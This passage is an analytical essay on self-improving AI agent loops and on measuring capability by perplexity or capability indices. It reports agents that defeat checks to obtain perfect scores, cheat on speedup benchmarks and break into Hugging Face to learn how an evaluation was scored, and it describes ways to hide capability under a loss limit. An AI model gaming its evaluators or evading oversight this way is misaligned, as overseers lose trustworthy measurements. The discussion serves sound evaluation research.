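| Huxley-Gödel Machine: family score | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A correlation of 0.285 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how well an agent's descendants do. The family score has an advantage because it uses descendants to predict descendants, but Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant.

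Part of the mismatch may be noise. A score from 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so it would predict poorly even if programming skill perfectly predicted how well an agent's descendants would perform. The family score is less noisy because it pools many more tests. The three rows also describe different trees produced by different systems. The results are good evidence that an agent's own test score is a poor guide to its potential, but they do not show how much of the problem would remain if the scores were exact.

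Wang and colleagues then ran all three systems from the same starting agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 test attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a gap of two tasks. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's best solved 50.0%, but the comparison is unfair because that system hit repeated errors after 360 attempts. The difference in computing time is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. In a longer run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

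An outside comparison also slightly favours the family score. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tested it with two language models on two benchmarks, with 12 runs in each of the four settings. On held-out tasks, it beat selection by the parent's own score in all four settings, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. But selection by the parent's own score used most of its testing budget on a preliminary stage, so it tried only 24 edits in the main search, compared with 144 or 176 for the family score.

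Darzi and colleagues' own method scored highest in all four settings, although in one it led the family score by only 0.1 points. It learns from earlier edits to predict the value of a new one from its text, which provides some information about an agent before it has run any tests. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, instead get early information by having a language model compare the code of two agents and pick the more promising one. The model never sees the benchmark tasks. A comparison costs about 4 cents, while a 50-task test costs $6. However, the comparison introduces another proxy, since an agent could rise in the rankings with code that merely looks promising to a language model.

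### Whether the improver improves

A family score is still a benchmark score, because it measures a family's potential to do well on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true potential of every agent's family could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, but only under several assumptions, including that nothing matters except the final agent's test results.

A more direct way to test how well an agent improves other agents is to have it do so. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, using AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites the code of another that carries out AI research tasks. They gave the rewriting job to an agent that AIDE² had produced and, for comparison, to one that human engineers had developed over two years. Each agent made three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point.

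The final scores averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The evolved agent reached that level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to draw conclusions, and more would have been too expensive. It is unknown whether the evolved agent was any better at improving agents. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this, because there is no reason to expect progress to speed up if each version scores higher but is no better at producing the next one.

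### Cheating by scored agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine has also produced a degenerate optimum. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used it to correct a fault in the agents' language model, which sometimes wrote as if it had run a software tool when it had not. An automatic check for signs of the fault gave each agent a score, with 2 the best possible. After 150 rounds, one agent had reduced the fault by legitimate means and scored 1.67. Another scored 2 after only two changes in its line of descent, one of which defeated the check without removing the fault.

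Selecting agents by score alone would have favoured the one that cheated. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking code from the agents during self-editing, and found that cheating was more common when the code was visible.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (Gray Swan, 2026), a security startup's public record of its own tests, gives cheating rates for AI agents across 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the lowest rate was 0.8% of runs, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates can differ widely even among one company's models.

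Even the lowest rate is high enough to matter in a long search. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If an edit to the agent's code causes the cheat, the loop will tend to keep that edit and pass it on, like the bias in the earlier toy model.

An agent may also look for information about the scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

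### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

A long search can find the weaknesses of an evaluator that never changes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. It extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine and divides the search into periods. During each period, a single AI evaluator judges all the agents' work, while the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. At the end of the period, the best rival replaces the current evaluator if it does better on those examples.

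The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. Otherwise, an agent that had done well under a lenient evaluator could stay near the top after a stricter one replaced it. The new evaluator may not be better, because the tests of evaluator accuracy are imprecise. If each evaluator's measured accuracy may be wrong by up to 3 points, the new one could be up to 6 points less accurate than the old one.

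The method worked well for programming, where the evolving evaluator reviewed code alongside the usual automatic tests. The best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, compared with 75.0% for a similar system without the evolving evaluator.

Scientific papers have no automatic test, so the writing agents depended entirely on AI reviewers. A reviewer from the comparison system, which kept its evaluators fixed, accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this bias, Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted. They then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting those papers and for agreeing with human decisions on other papers. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time.

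This corrects the leniency, but it may not make the reviewer a better judge of AI-written papers. The extra reward treats all the collected papers as bad, though no human reviewer had read them. A reviewer could earn it by recognising AI style and rejecting the paper for that. Equal acceptance rates would be the right result only if the two groups of papers were equally good.

On average, four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best new writing agent, compared with 21.8% of those by the comparison system's. But one reviewer accepted 5% of the new agent's papers and another accepted 86%. The reviewers disagreed so much that the average is weak evidence that the papers were good.

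A similar problem appeared in mathematics. A panel of AI graders gave the best evolved proof-writer an average of 4.33 marks out of 7, slightly more than the 4.07 it gave a system designed by people. Yet only 48.3% of the evolved system's proofs got full marks, compared with 55.0% for the human-designed system. The evolved system's average was higher because it produced more proofs that were nearly complete. Both differences are within the margin of error, but they point in opposite directions, and a mathematician would probably care more about the complete proofs.

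The reference examples with known answers check the evaluators, but not the writers and provers. If a writer discovers a flaw that reviewers miss and that none of these examples contains, a reviewer can keep missing it without being replaced.

### Scores the agent never sees

AIDE² uses a fixed, hidden evaluation to select rewrites of a research agent. While working on a task, the agent sees a public score and tries to raise it. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The system keeps a rewrite only if its average private score beats the best so far. Every version gets the same amount of money for each task, so none can win by spending more on computing.

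In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the private score from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749. On four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the selection, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the human-built one. Two more runs of the same procedure accepted two and four rewrites.

The agents also cheated less, although the selection did not measure cheating directly. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by asking agents to speed up small pieces of graphics-processor code. The agents could see how fast each piece ran in isolation, and the researchers then measured how much of the speedup remained in a full training program. By this measure, the original agent cheated in 21 of 38 cases (55%) and the final agent in 12 (32%). The human-built agent cheated in 39%.

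The likely reason is that tricks that raise only the public score don't improve the score on private data, so the selection process did not favour them. One change in the final agent was a standing reminder to its language model that private data would decide the score. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes had reduced the cheating. If the reminder was largely responsible, the agent might cheat more on a task where it was told that nobody would check.

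The private scores are hidden from the agent doing the research, but the agent doing the rewriting sees them after every attempt, and with 99 attempts a high score could easily be luck. If a poor rewrite gets a lucky score, it becomes the starting point for the next edit, and better versions may fail to beat its inflated score. Testing on the outside benchmarks would reveal this afterwards but would not correct the earlier selection.

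Useless code can survive as well. The final agent contained a rule for avoiding solutions with suspiciously lucky scores, but Srikanth and colleagues replayed its runs on the outside benchmarks and found that the rule had never changed a choice. It was presumably added along with a useful change.

Another rewrite affected the scoring process. On one task, the private scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues rightly point out that the system fixed the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair also made a higher score possible, which gave it an advantage in selection. A rewrite that corrupted the script to raise the agent's score would have had the same advantage.

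Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not see the checking code, so hiding the scorer would not have prevented the perfect score. The check failed because it relied on evidence the agent produced about itself. A new evaluator might have caught the trick, but the Red Queen system would have had no basis for promoting that evaluator unless the system's reference examples included a similar trick. Someone would have had to think of such a trick beforehand, or find it by checking whether the fault was gone.

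## Prediction error and capability indices as single numbers for intelligence

Researchers learn little from a benchmark once agents can solve all its tasks, and its scores can be misleading well before that if the agents find a flaw in its scorer. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for comparing AI systems by a number that measures how well each predicts text it has never seen, which requires no test questions. The main alternative is a capability index, one number for overall ability that researchers fit to a model's scores on many benchmarks. The two measures produce different rankings of models and different dates for when progress sped up.

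### Prediction and compression

A program that predicts text can also compress it. Suppose a language model gives the three words of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as they come up. A method called arithmetic coding turns those predictions into a short file:

1. Take the line from 0 to 1 and divide it among all the possible first words, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. The actual first word gets a stretch of length 1/2.
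2. Divide that stretch among the possible second words in the same way, then divide the second word's stretch among the possible third words. The whole message ends up with a stretch of length 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64.
3. Store a binary number that falls inside this final stretch. Since −log₂(1/64) is 6, about six digits are enough.
4. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions, checks where the number falls and recovers the words.

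The losses on the three words are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and their sum is the length of the compressed file to within a bit or two. A lower log-loss therefore means better compression. The conversion also works in reverse. A compressor that needs 3 bits for one continuation of a sentence and 5 bits for another in effect gives the first four times the probability of the second.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a huge amount of data. The reasoning is that text contains regularities that a program can exploit only by working out what produced them. If a document contains "3,417 × 28 =", a model that cannot multiply has to guess the next five digits and needs about 16.6 bits to encode them, while a model that can multiply needs almost none. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI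 opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team behind GPT-4.5 took a similar view and connected it with Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that, like AIXI, favours the shortest programs able to reproduce the data.

A problem with log-loss is that it counts every bit of improvement equally, wherever it comes from. If a million words of text contain 300 multiplications, a model that learns to multiply reduces its total loss by about 5,000 bits. A model that instead gets better at predicting commas, common phrases and standard headings, by just 0.01 bits a word, reduces its total loss by 10,000 bits and so ends up with the lower loss.

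Strictly, the compressed size should include the model, because the receiver needs a copy of it. A 100-gigabyte model has not usefully compressed a 1-gigabyte encyclopaedia even if it reduces the text to nothing. Researchers avoid this problem by measuring loss on held-out data, which the model cannot have stored.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (April 2024) used a model's average score on knowledge, coding and mathematics benchmarks as a stand-in for intelligence, and compared it with the number of bits per character the model needed to compress outside texts. The relation was almost a straight line across the models examined. This was striking evidence at the time, but the study came out a few months before the first reasoning models, which now do much of the work that the benchmarks measure. A correlation between models also doesn't establish that every method of lowering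 the loss will raise the scores.

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) repeated the comparison for models that write code, after giving each model a little extra training so that differences in format would not affect the results. It found a logarithmic relation. If the relation were linear, a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 bits per character would correspond to the same gain in ability as a drop from 0.4 to 0.3. If it is logarithmic, the second gain is about 29% larger, because the second drop is a larger proportional reduction. The two curves are hard to tell apart over a narrow range, but they give different forecasts for models with a much lower loss than any of today's.

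### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI measures the prediction error, or loss, of its base models (those that have finished pretraining on text but have not yet had reinforcement learning) on the company's own source code. Notes titled *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff who call this code their best held-out data and joke that "a model is its monorepo loss", a monorepo being a single store for all of a company's code. The code is not on the public internet, which protects well against memorising, but the protection is weaker if AI systems wrote some of the code, since a new model may easily predict its predecessors' style.

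The table gives the main figures from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), along with the perplexities calculated from them. Log-perplexity is another name for log-loss. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, OpenAI's version uses natural logarithms, so dividing a value by 0.693 gives bits.

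| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

In the best-known case, a seemingly tiny difference in prediction error had a large effect. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with an error of about 0.76, solutions to old problems began to appear one after another in a single thread on the company's chat system. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be, and suspects that nobody may be testing for them.

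He argues that benchmarks become less useful as models master them, while perplexity has remained a consistent measure for years and has been a reliable sign of new abilities. He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. Then they would set the next limit.

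Pachocki concedes four weaknesses:

- Comparison: each company measures on its own data, so OpenAI's 0.76 cannot be set beside a figure from Google or Anthropic.
- Detachment from tasks: the number does not tell anyone what a model can do. Yudkowsky remarked when the graph came out that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.
- Blindness to later training: reasoning step by step makes models far more capable but does not lower their perplexity.
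- Unknown floor: some of the text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.3, but 38% if the floor is 0.6.

Log-loss also depends on how much probability a model gives the correct answer, so a model can have a lower loss and still get fewer answers right. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A gets 90 right, giving the correct answer a probability of 60% on those and 40% on the other 10. Model B gets 80 right, giving the correct answer 95% on those and 30% on the other 20. Model A's average log-loss is 0.80 bits and model B's is 0.41, so the less accurate model has a much better score.

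*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off between confidence and accuracy. It also proves that if a compact model of the usual transformer design predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it makes a mistake and still has very low perplexity. One wrong word barely raises the average loss over 10,000 words, even if it is the word that matters. The theorem doesn't show that such sequences are common, so loss may still be closely related to ability on ordinary text.

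### The break in early 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

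The factor of seven is uncertain. METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). There are only 13 models, few of them from after the break, so a single unusual model can change the second slope substantially.

The cause is also uncertain. AI may have begun to speed up AI research, but the pseudonymous gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the curve steepened because OpenAI was catching up, helped by computing power it had previously been unable to use. gw does not claim to know that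 this is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, fits this explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

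The philosopher Toby Ord has raised another worry, that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. He also passes on a more specific concern, that the graph may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

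A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but a given text contains fewer of them. In this invented example, two models read the same 1,000 characters of code.

| | Model with short tokens | Model with long tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 300 | 250 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Total loss | 270 | 250 |
| Bits per character | 0.39 | 0.36 |

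The model with long tokens is the better predictor, although its loss per token is higher. The fix is to divide the total loss by something that does not depend on the tokeniser, such as the number of characters. The 2024 compression study did this, and Karpathy's autoresearch does much the same by measuring loss in bits per byte.

If OpenAI made no correction and the new tokeniser raised the loss per token by 5%, GPT-4o's published loss of about 0.904, barely lower than GPT-4's, would have been about 0.86 with the old tokeniser. Some real progress in 2024 would then be missing from the graph, making the early line too flat and exaggerating the contrast between the two periods. This would not explain the steep fall in 2026, unless the tokeniser changed again or the measurement changed in some other way.

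### What a base model's loss leaves out

Anthropic released its curve with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it, most obviously that it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Four OpenAI models show how much this omission matters.

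| Model | Base model's log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights this example. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which trained o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. A self-improvement loop choosing between GPT-4.5 and o3 would keep GPT-4.5 if it selected for lower loss and o3 if it selected for a higher index score.

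These pairs are strong evidence that loss doesn't measure the ability of a finished model. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's broader claim, because they compare a base model's loss with a product's benchmark scores, and the products had very different amounts of reinforcement learning. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. If that is right, a low loss is a sign of a model's potential. A fairer test would give two base models the same reinforcement learning and see whether the one with the lower loss performed better.

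OpenAI's loss shows a break in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a matching one. In a research note that Techkoll summarises, METR researchers offer a related explanation, suggesting that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from being allowed to write many tokens. Benchmarks allow long answers, so greater gains from writing at length can raise an index while the loss stays flat. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in their use of long answers until 2025, and more in next-token prediction since. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

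### How a capability index is fitted

The best-known capability index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Anthropic uses an adapted version. Both rely on item response theory, a set of methods psychologists developed for exams in which candidates answer different questions. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, explains that the method places models and benchmarks on a common scale, even if most models have taken only some of the tests.

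In a standard version, every model has an ability *c*, and every benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*)))

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores are closest to all the known scores. For example, two benchmarks might both have a slope of 1, with a difficulty of 0 for the easy one and 3 for the hard one. A model that scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one has an ability of 2. Another model that took only the hard benchmark and scored 50% has an ability of 3, so its expected score on the easy one is 95%. The two models can be compared although they have only one test in common.

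This method lets the index outlast individual benchmarks, since researchers can add harder ones as the old ones become too easy. But the units are arbitrary, because adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling the whole scale and halving the slopes. One analysis by Epoch AI puts the yearly improvement of the best models at about 0.6 units, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, while the scores in the table above run from 127 to 149. A gap of 22 points can be interpreted only by comparing it with other gaps on the same scale, and even equal gaps may not have equal practical importance.

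The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model, and the choice of benchmarks determines how much each kind of ability counts towards that number. If a model raises its benchmark scores by memorising answers or exploiting the scorer, its index rises too.

The index becomes less reliable at the top of the scale. On the easy benchmark above, a rise from 98% to 99% implies the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 67%. A few mislabelled questions could therefore change a strong model's score substantially, unless the index also includes harder tests. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. The width of that range is nearly a third of the gap between the scores of GPT-4o and o3.

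Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The note *Epoch AI* points out that few results connect Anthropic's own tests with the public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The first weakness Pachocki names, the difficulty of comparing companies, applies here too.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, nearly two years before the acceleration in OpenAI's loss. This was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In a comment on LessWrong, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist splits the trend by company. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and took the lead, so the trend for the best models became OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the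 same benefit from reinforcement learning a year or so later, though many people had credited coding agents. The data are sparse, but any record of the best score so far can bend when one company overtakes another, even if no company sped up at that moment.

### Looking better and looking worse

The worry about proxies so far, that a system will score better than it deserves, is the right one for a self-improvement loop that targets a low loss. A program that could choose its own tokeniser could split the 1,000 characters of code in the earlier example into 1,000 single-character tokens. Even if its total loss stayed at 250, its loss per token would fall from 1.00 to 0.25. A program that could choose the text could lower its loss further by choosing blank pages, as in the dark room.

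Pachocki's proposal reverses the incentive. If developers may not go below a certain loss, a company that wants to keep advancing gains from a model that looks worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, since one can write nearly anything without that letter. But it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite. A single Z in the held-out text therefore makes both the average loss and the perplexity infinite, which is a worse score than a model would get by picking tokens at random.

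Anyone checking the model would notice an infinite perplexity, but a company could raise the loss less noticeably by blending the model's predictions with random ones. Suppose every token gets 80% of the probability the model gave it, plus a minute share of the remaining 20%. The loss then rises by at most −ln 0.8, or 0.22. A model with a loss of 0.76 would measure about 0.98, almost the same as GPT-3.5, and the company could remove the blend whenever it wanted to use the model.

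A low loss is much harder to fake than a high one. If the held-out text really is secret and someone else controls the tokeniser, a model can achieve a low loss only by being good at predicting that kind of text. A low loss is therefore good evidence of at least one ability, but a high loss is poor evidence that any ability is missing, so loss is more trustworthy as a target than as a limit.

The same is true to some extent of a capability index. A model is unlikely to solve a hard, unseen problem by accident, but a developer can easily train it to answer wrongly. Because an index can be calculated with some results missing, a developer could also leave out the model's weakest benchmarks to reach a target, or its strongest to stay under a limit.

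Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the pretraining code and datasets, and briefly train the models further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. That should deal with the missing Z and the random blend. Other cases are harder, because it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have good reasons to use an unusual tokeniser, or to train its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps instead of continuing a text. Each of these choices could raise the measured loss. So could training data that harm prediction in a way the auditors' extra training does not easily undo.

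Companies could also comply with the limit on pretraining and put their effort elsewhere. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's reply, the limit would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could most likely build smarter AIs despite the limit. They use the term "overhang" for the second problem, in which better training methods accumulate unused. If someone stole those methods, or the limit was lifted, progress could jump most of the way back to where it would have been without the limit.

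### The case for an imperfect limit

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favour the proposal, though they think others would be better. They argue that a limit on loss is a definite number, so it is harder to get round than a requirement that each company argue convincingly that its model is safe. An outside body could fairly easily put together one secret dataset for all the companies, which would make their models much easier to compare. Egregious cheating would probably come to light, and the rules could then be amended. An overhang does harm on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and a limit that is lifted gradually need not cause a jump. A perplexity limit is incomplete because it ignores reinforcement learning, but they see no reason to think it would be worse than nothing unless it displaced better rules.

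That last condition matters because, if companies treated a limit on loss as their whole duty, the pressure towards reinforcement learning that Kaplan describes could leave models no less capable and harder to understand. Larsen and colleagues expect the benefit of having any real standard to outweigh this, but that is a judgement about politics that the loss data can't settle. They would also like to restrict progress in training methods, which would reduce the overhang, and want a reasonable third party to apply the rules, though Pachocki's post does not specify one.

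Others make a more limited case. Mowshowitz argues that the figures need not be comparable between companies at first, because changes in one company's models over time are already informative. He quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power because much of the recent acceleration comes from using the same computing power more efficiently, which changes the loss but not the amount of computing power used.

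Since Pachocki's limits would rest on "perplexity and other measurements", one natural design is to set limits on both loss and the capability index, and stop a model that crosses either. Of GPT-4.5 and o3, a loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped only GPT-4.5, and a capability index limit of 145 would have stopped only o3. To evade both limits, a company would have to hide its model's skill at prediction as well as its skill at tasks. The equivalent precaution in a self-improvement loop is to keep an edit only if it improves both measures, a rule that would have rejected the step from GPT-4.5 to o3.

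## Checking a measure of intelligence against outcomes

If a self-improvement loop keeps only the edits that improve both of two measures, it is protected against a flaw in one of them but not against a flaw that both share. Psychologists have the same problem when they test people, so they look for evidence beyond a test's agreement with other tests.

A reliable test gives nearly the same score when someone takes it twice or takes two equivalent versions. Construct validity means that the score reflects the concept the designers meant to measure, such as intelligence, and not something else, such as reading speed. Predictive validity means that the score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as job performance.

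Reliability is the easiest to establish, because the tester only has to repeat the test. In the earlier toy model, a score is the sum of skill, bias and luck, with variances of 1, 4 and 4. Reliability is the share of the variance that does not come from luck, which is 5/9, or 56%. Repeating the test until the luck averages out would raise reliability to 100%, but skill would still account for only a fifth of the variance. A valid test still needs to be reliable, because its correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, which here is √0.56, or about 0.75.

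### Why agreement between tests proves little

Suppose ten benchmarks cover ten subjects, from law to chemistry, but a model's scores depend entirely on its familiarity with tests, which helps it rule out implausible options and answer in the expected format. All ten benchmarks would rank the models in the same order, and every correlation between them would be 1. A capability index would fit the scores perfectly with a single number per model, but that number would measure familiarity with tests.

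An eleventh benchmark of the same kind would agree with the other ten. To expose the flaw, someone would have to compare the scores with a result that doesn't depend on familiarity with tests. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues similarly for trying models on a person's actual work, because all the benchmarks seem to be running into the same bottlenecks. Many benchmarks also have faults of their own. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, of the eight benchmarks Epoch AI reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

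Predictive validity can also disappear once people start optimising the score. A child who knows 10,000 of the 20,000 words in a dictionary will know about 20 of 40 words picked at random, so a 40-word test gives a good estimate of vocabulary. If a tutor teaches the child the other 20 words, the child scores 40 and appears to know the whole dictionary, though the true figure is 10,020. A researcher who studied only children who had never seen the list might find an almost perfect correlation between score and vocabulary, with no sign that tutoring could remove it.

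Even without any tutoring, a correlation across many models can be a poor guide to the difference between two similar ones, which is the comparison a self-improvement loop nearly always makes. Suppose performance at real work equals a benchmark score plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Across models whose scores have a standard deviation of 15, the correlation between score and performance is 0.95. Among the leading models, whose scores might have a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.37.

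### A judge weaker than the system

When work can't be checked automatically, a person or another model has to judge it, which gets harder as systems become more capable than their judges. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A weak judge adds bias as well as noise. Suppose a judge notices 90% of obvious mistakes and 10% of subtle ones. Version A of a system makes 10 obvious mistakes, and version B makes 20 subtle ones. The judge finds nine mistakes in A and two in B, so it prefers B, even though B makes twice as many mistakes. A loop that relied on this judge would gradually replace obvious mistakes with subtle ones while its scores improved.

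A weak judge can still be accurate when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Outcomes can help a weak judge in a similar way, since a beginner who cannot follow a grandmaster's reasoning can still see who won the game.

### Progress on a sealed test

One proposal would at least guarantee that a system's measured progress is real progress on a particular test. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, start from compression progress, Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding an agent for getting better at compressing its experience. They measure the improvement on a sealed test, which the agent cannot see, choose or change. If *L*₁ is the model's average log-loss on that test after round 1, *L*₂ after round 2 and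 so on, then

reward for round *t* = *L*ₜ₋₁ − *L*ₜ

Suppose the loss starts at 3.0 and goes to 2.5, then 2.7, then 2.2. The rewards are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.8. That is exactly the drop from 3.0 to 2.2. The same thing happens over any number of rounds, because each intermediate loss appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign:

(*L*₀ − *L*₁) + (*L*₁ − *L*₂) + … + (*L*ₜ₋₁ − *L*ₜ) = *L*₀ − *L*ₜ

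The rewards form a telescoping sum, so an agent can accumulate reward only by reducing its loss. Since the loss has a minimum, the total reward has a maximum. Random noise can't produce reward forever either, because the loss stops falling once the model predicts the noise as well as possible.

A real test has a limited number of questions, so it only estimates the loss on the whole range of questions it came from. Let Δ be the largest error in that estimate for any model the agent might become. The measured loss at the start can be too high by at most Δ, and the measured loss at the end can be too low by at most Δ. Therefore

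measured progress ≤ (*L*₀ + Δ) − (*L*ₜ − Δ) = true progress + 2Δ

The number of rounds does not appear in the bound because only the first and last losses remain after the cancellation. A computer has checked this part of the proof.

The guarantee is useful only if Δ is small. If the agent can become any of *N* models, the test has *n* independently chosen questions and no loss exceeds *R*, then with probability at least 1 − δ

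Δ ≤ *R* × √(ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*))

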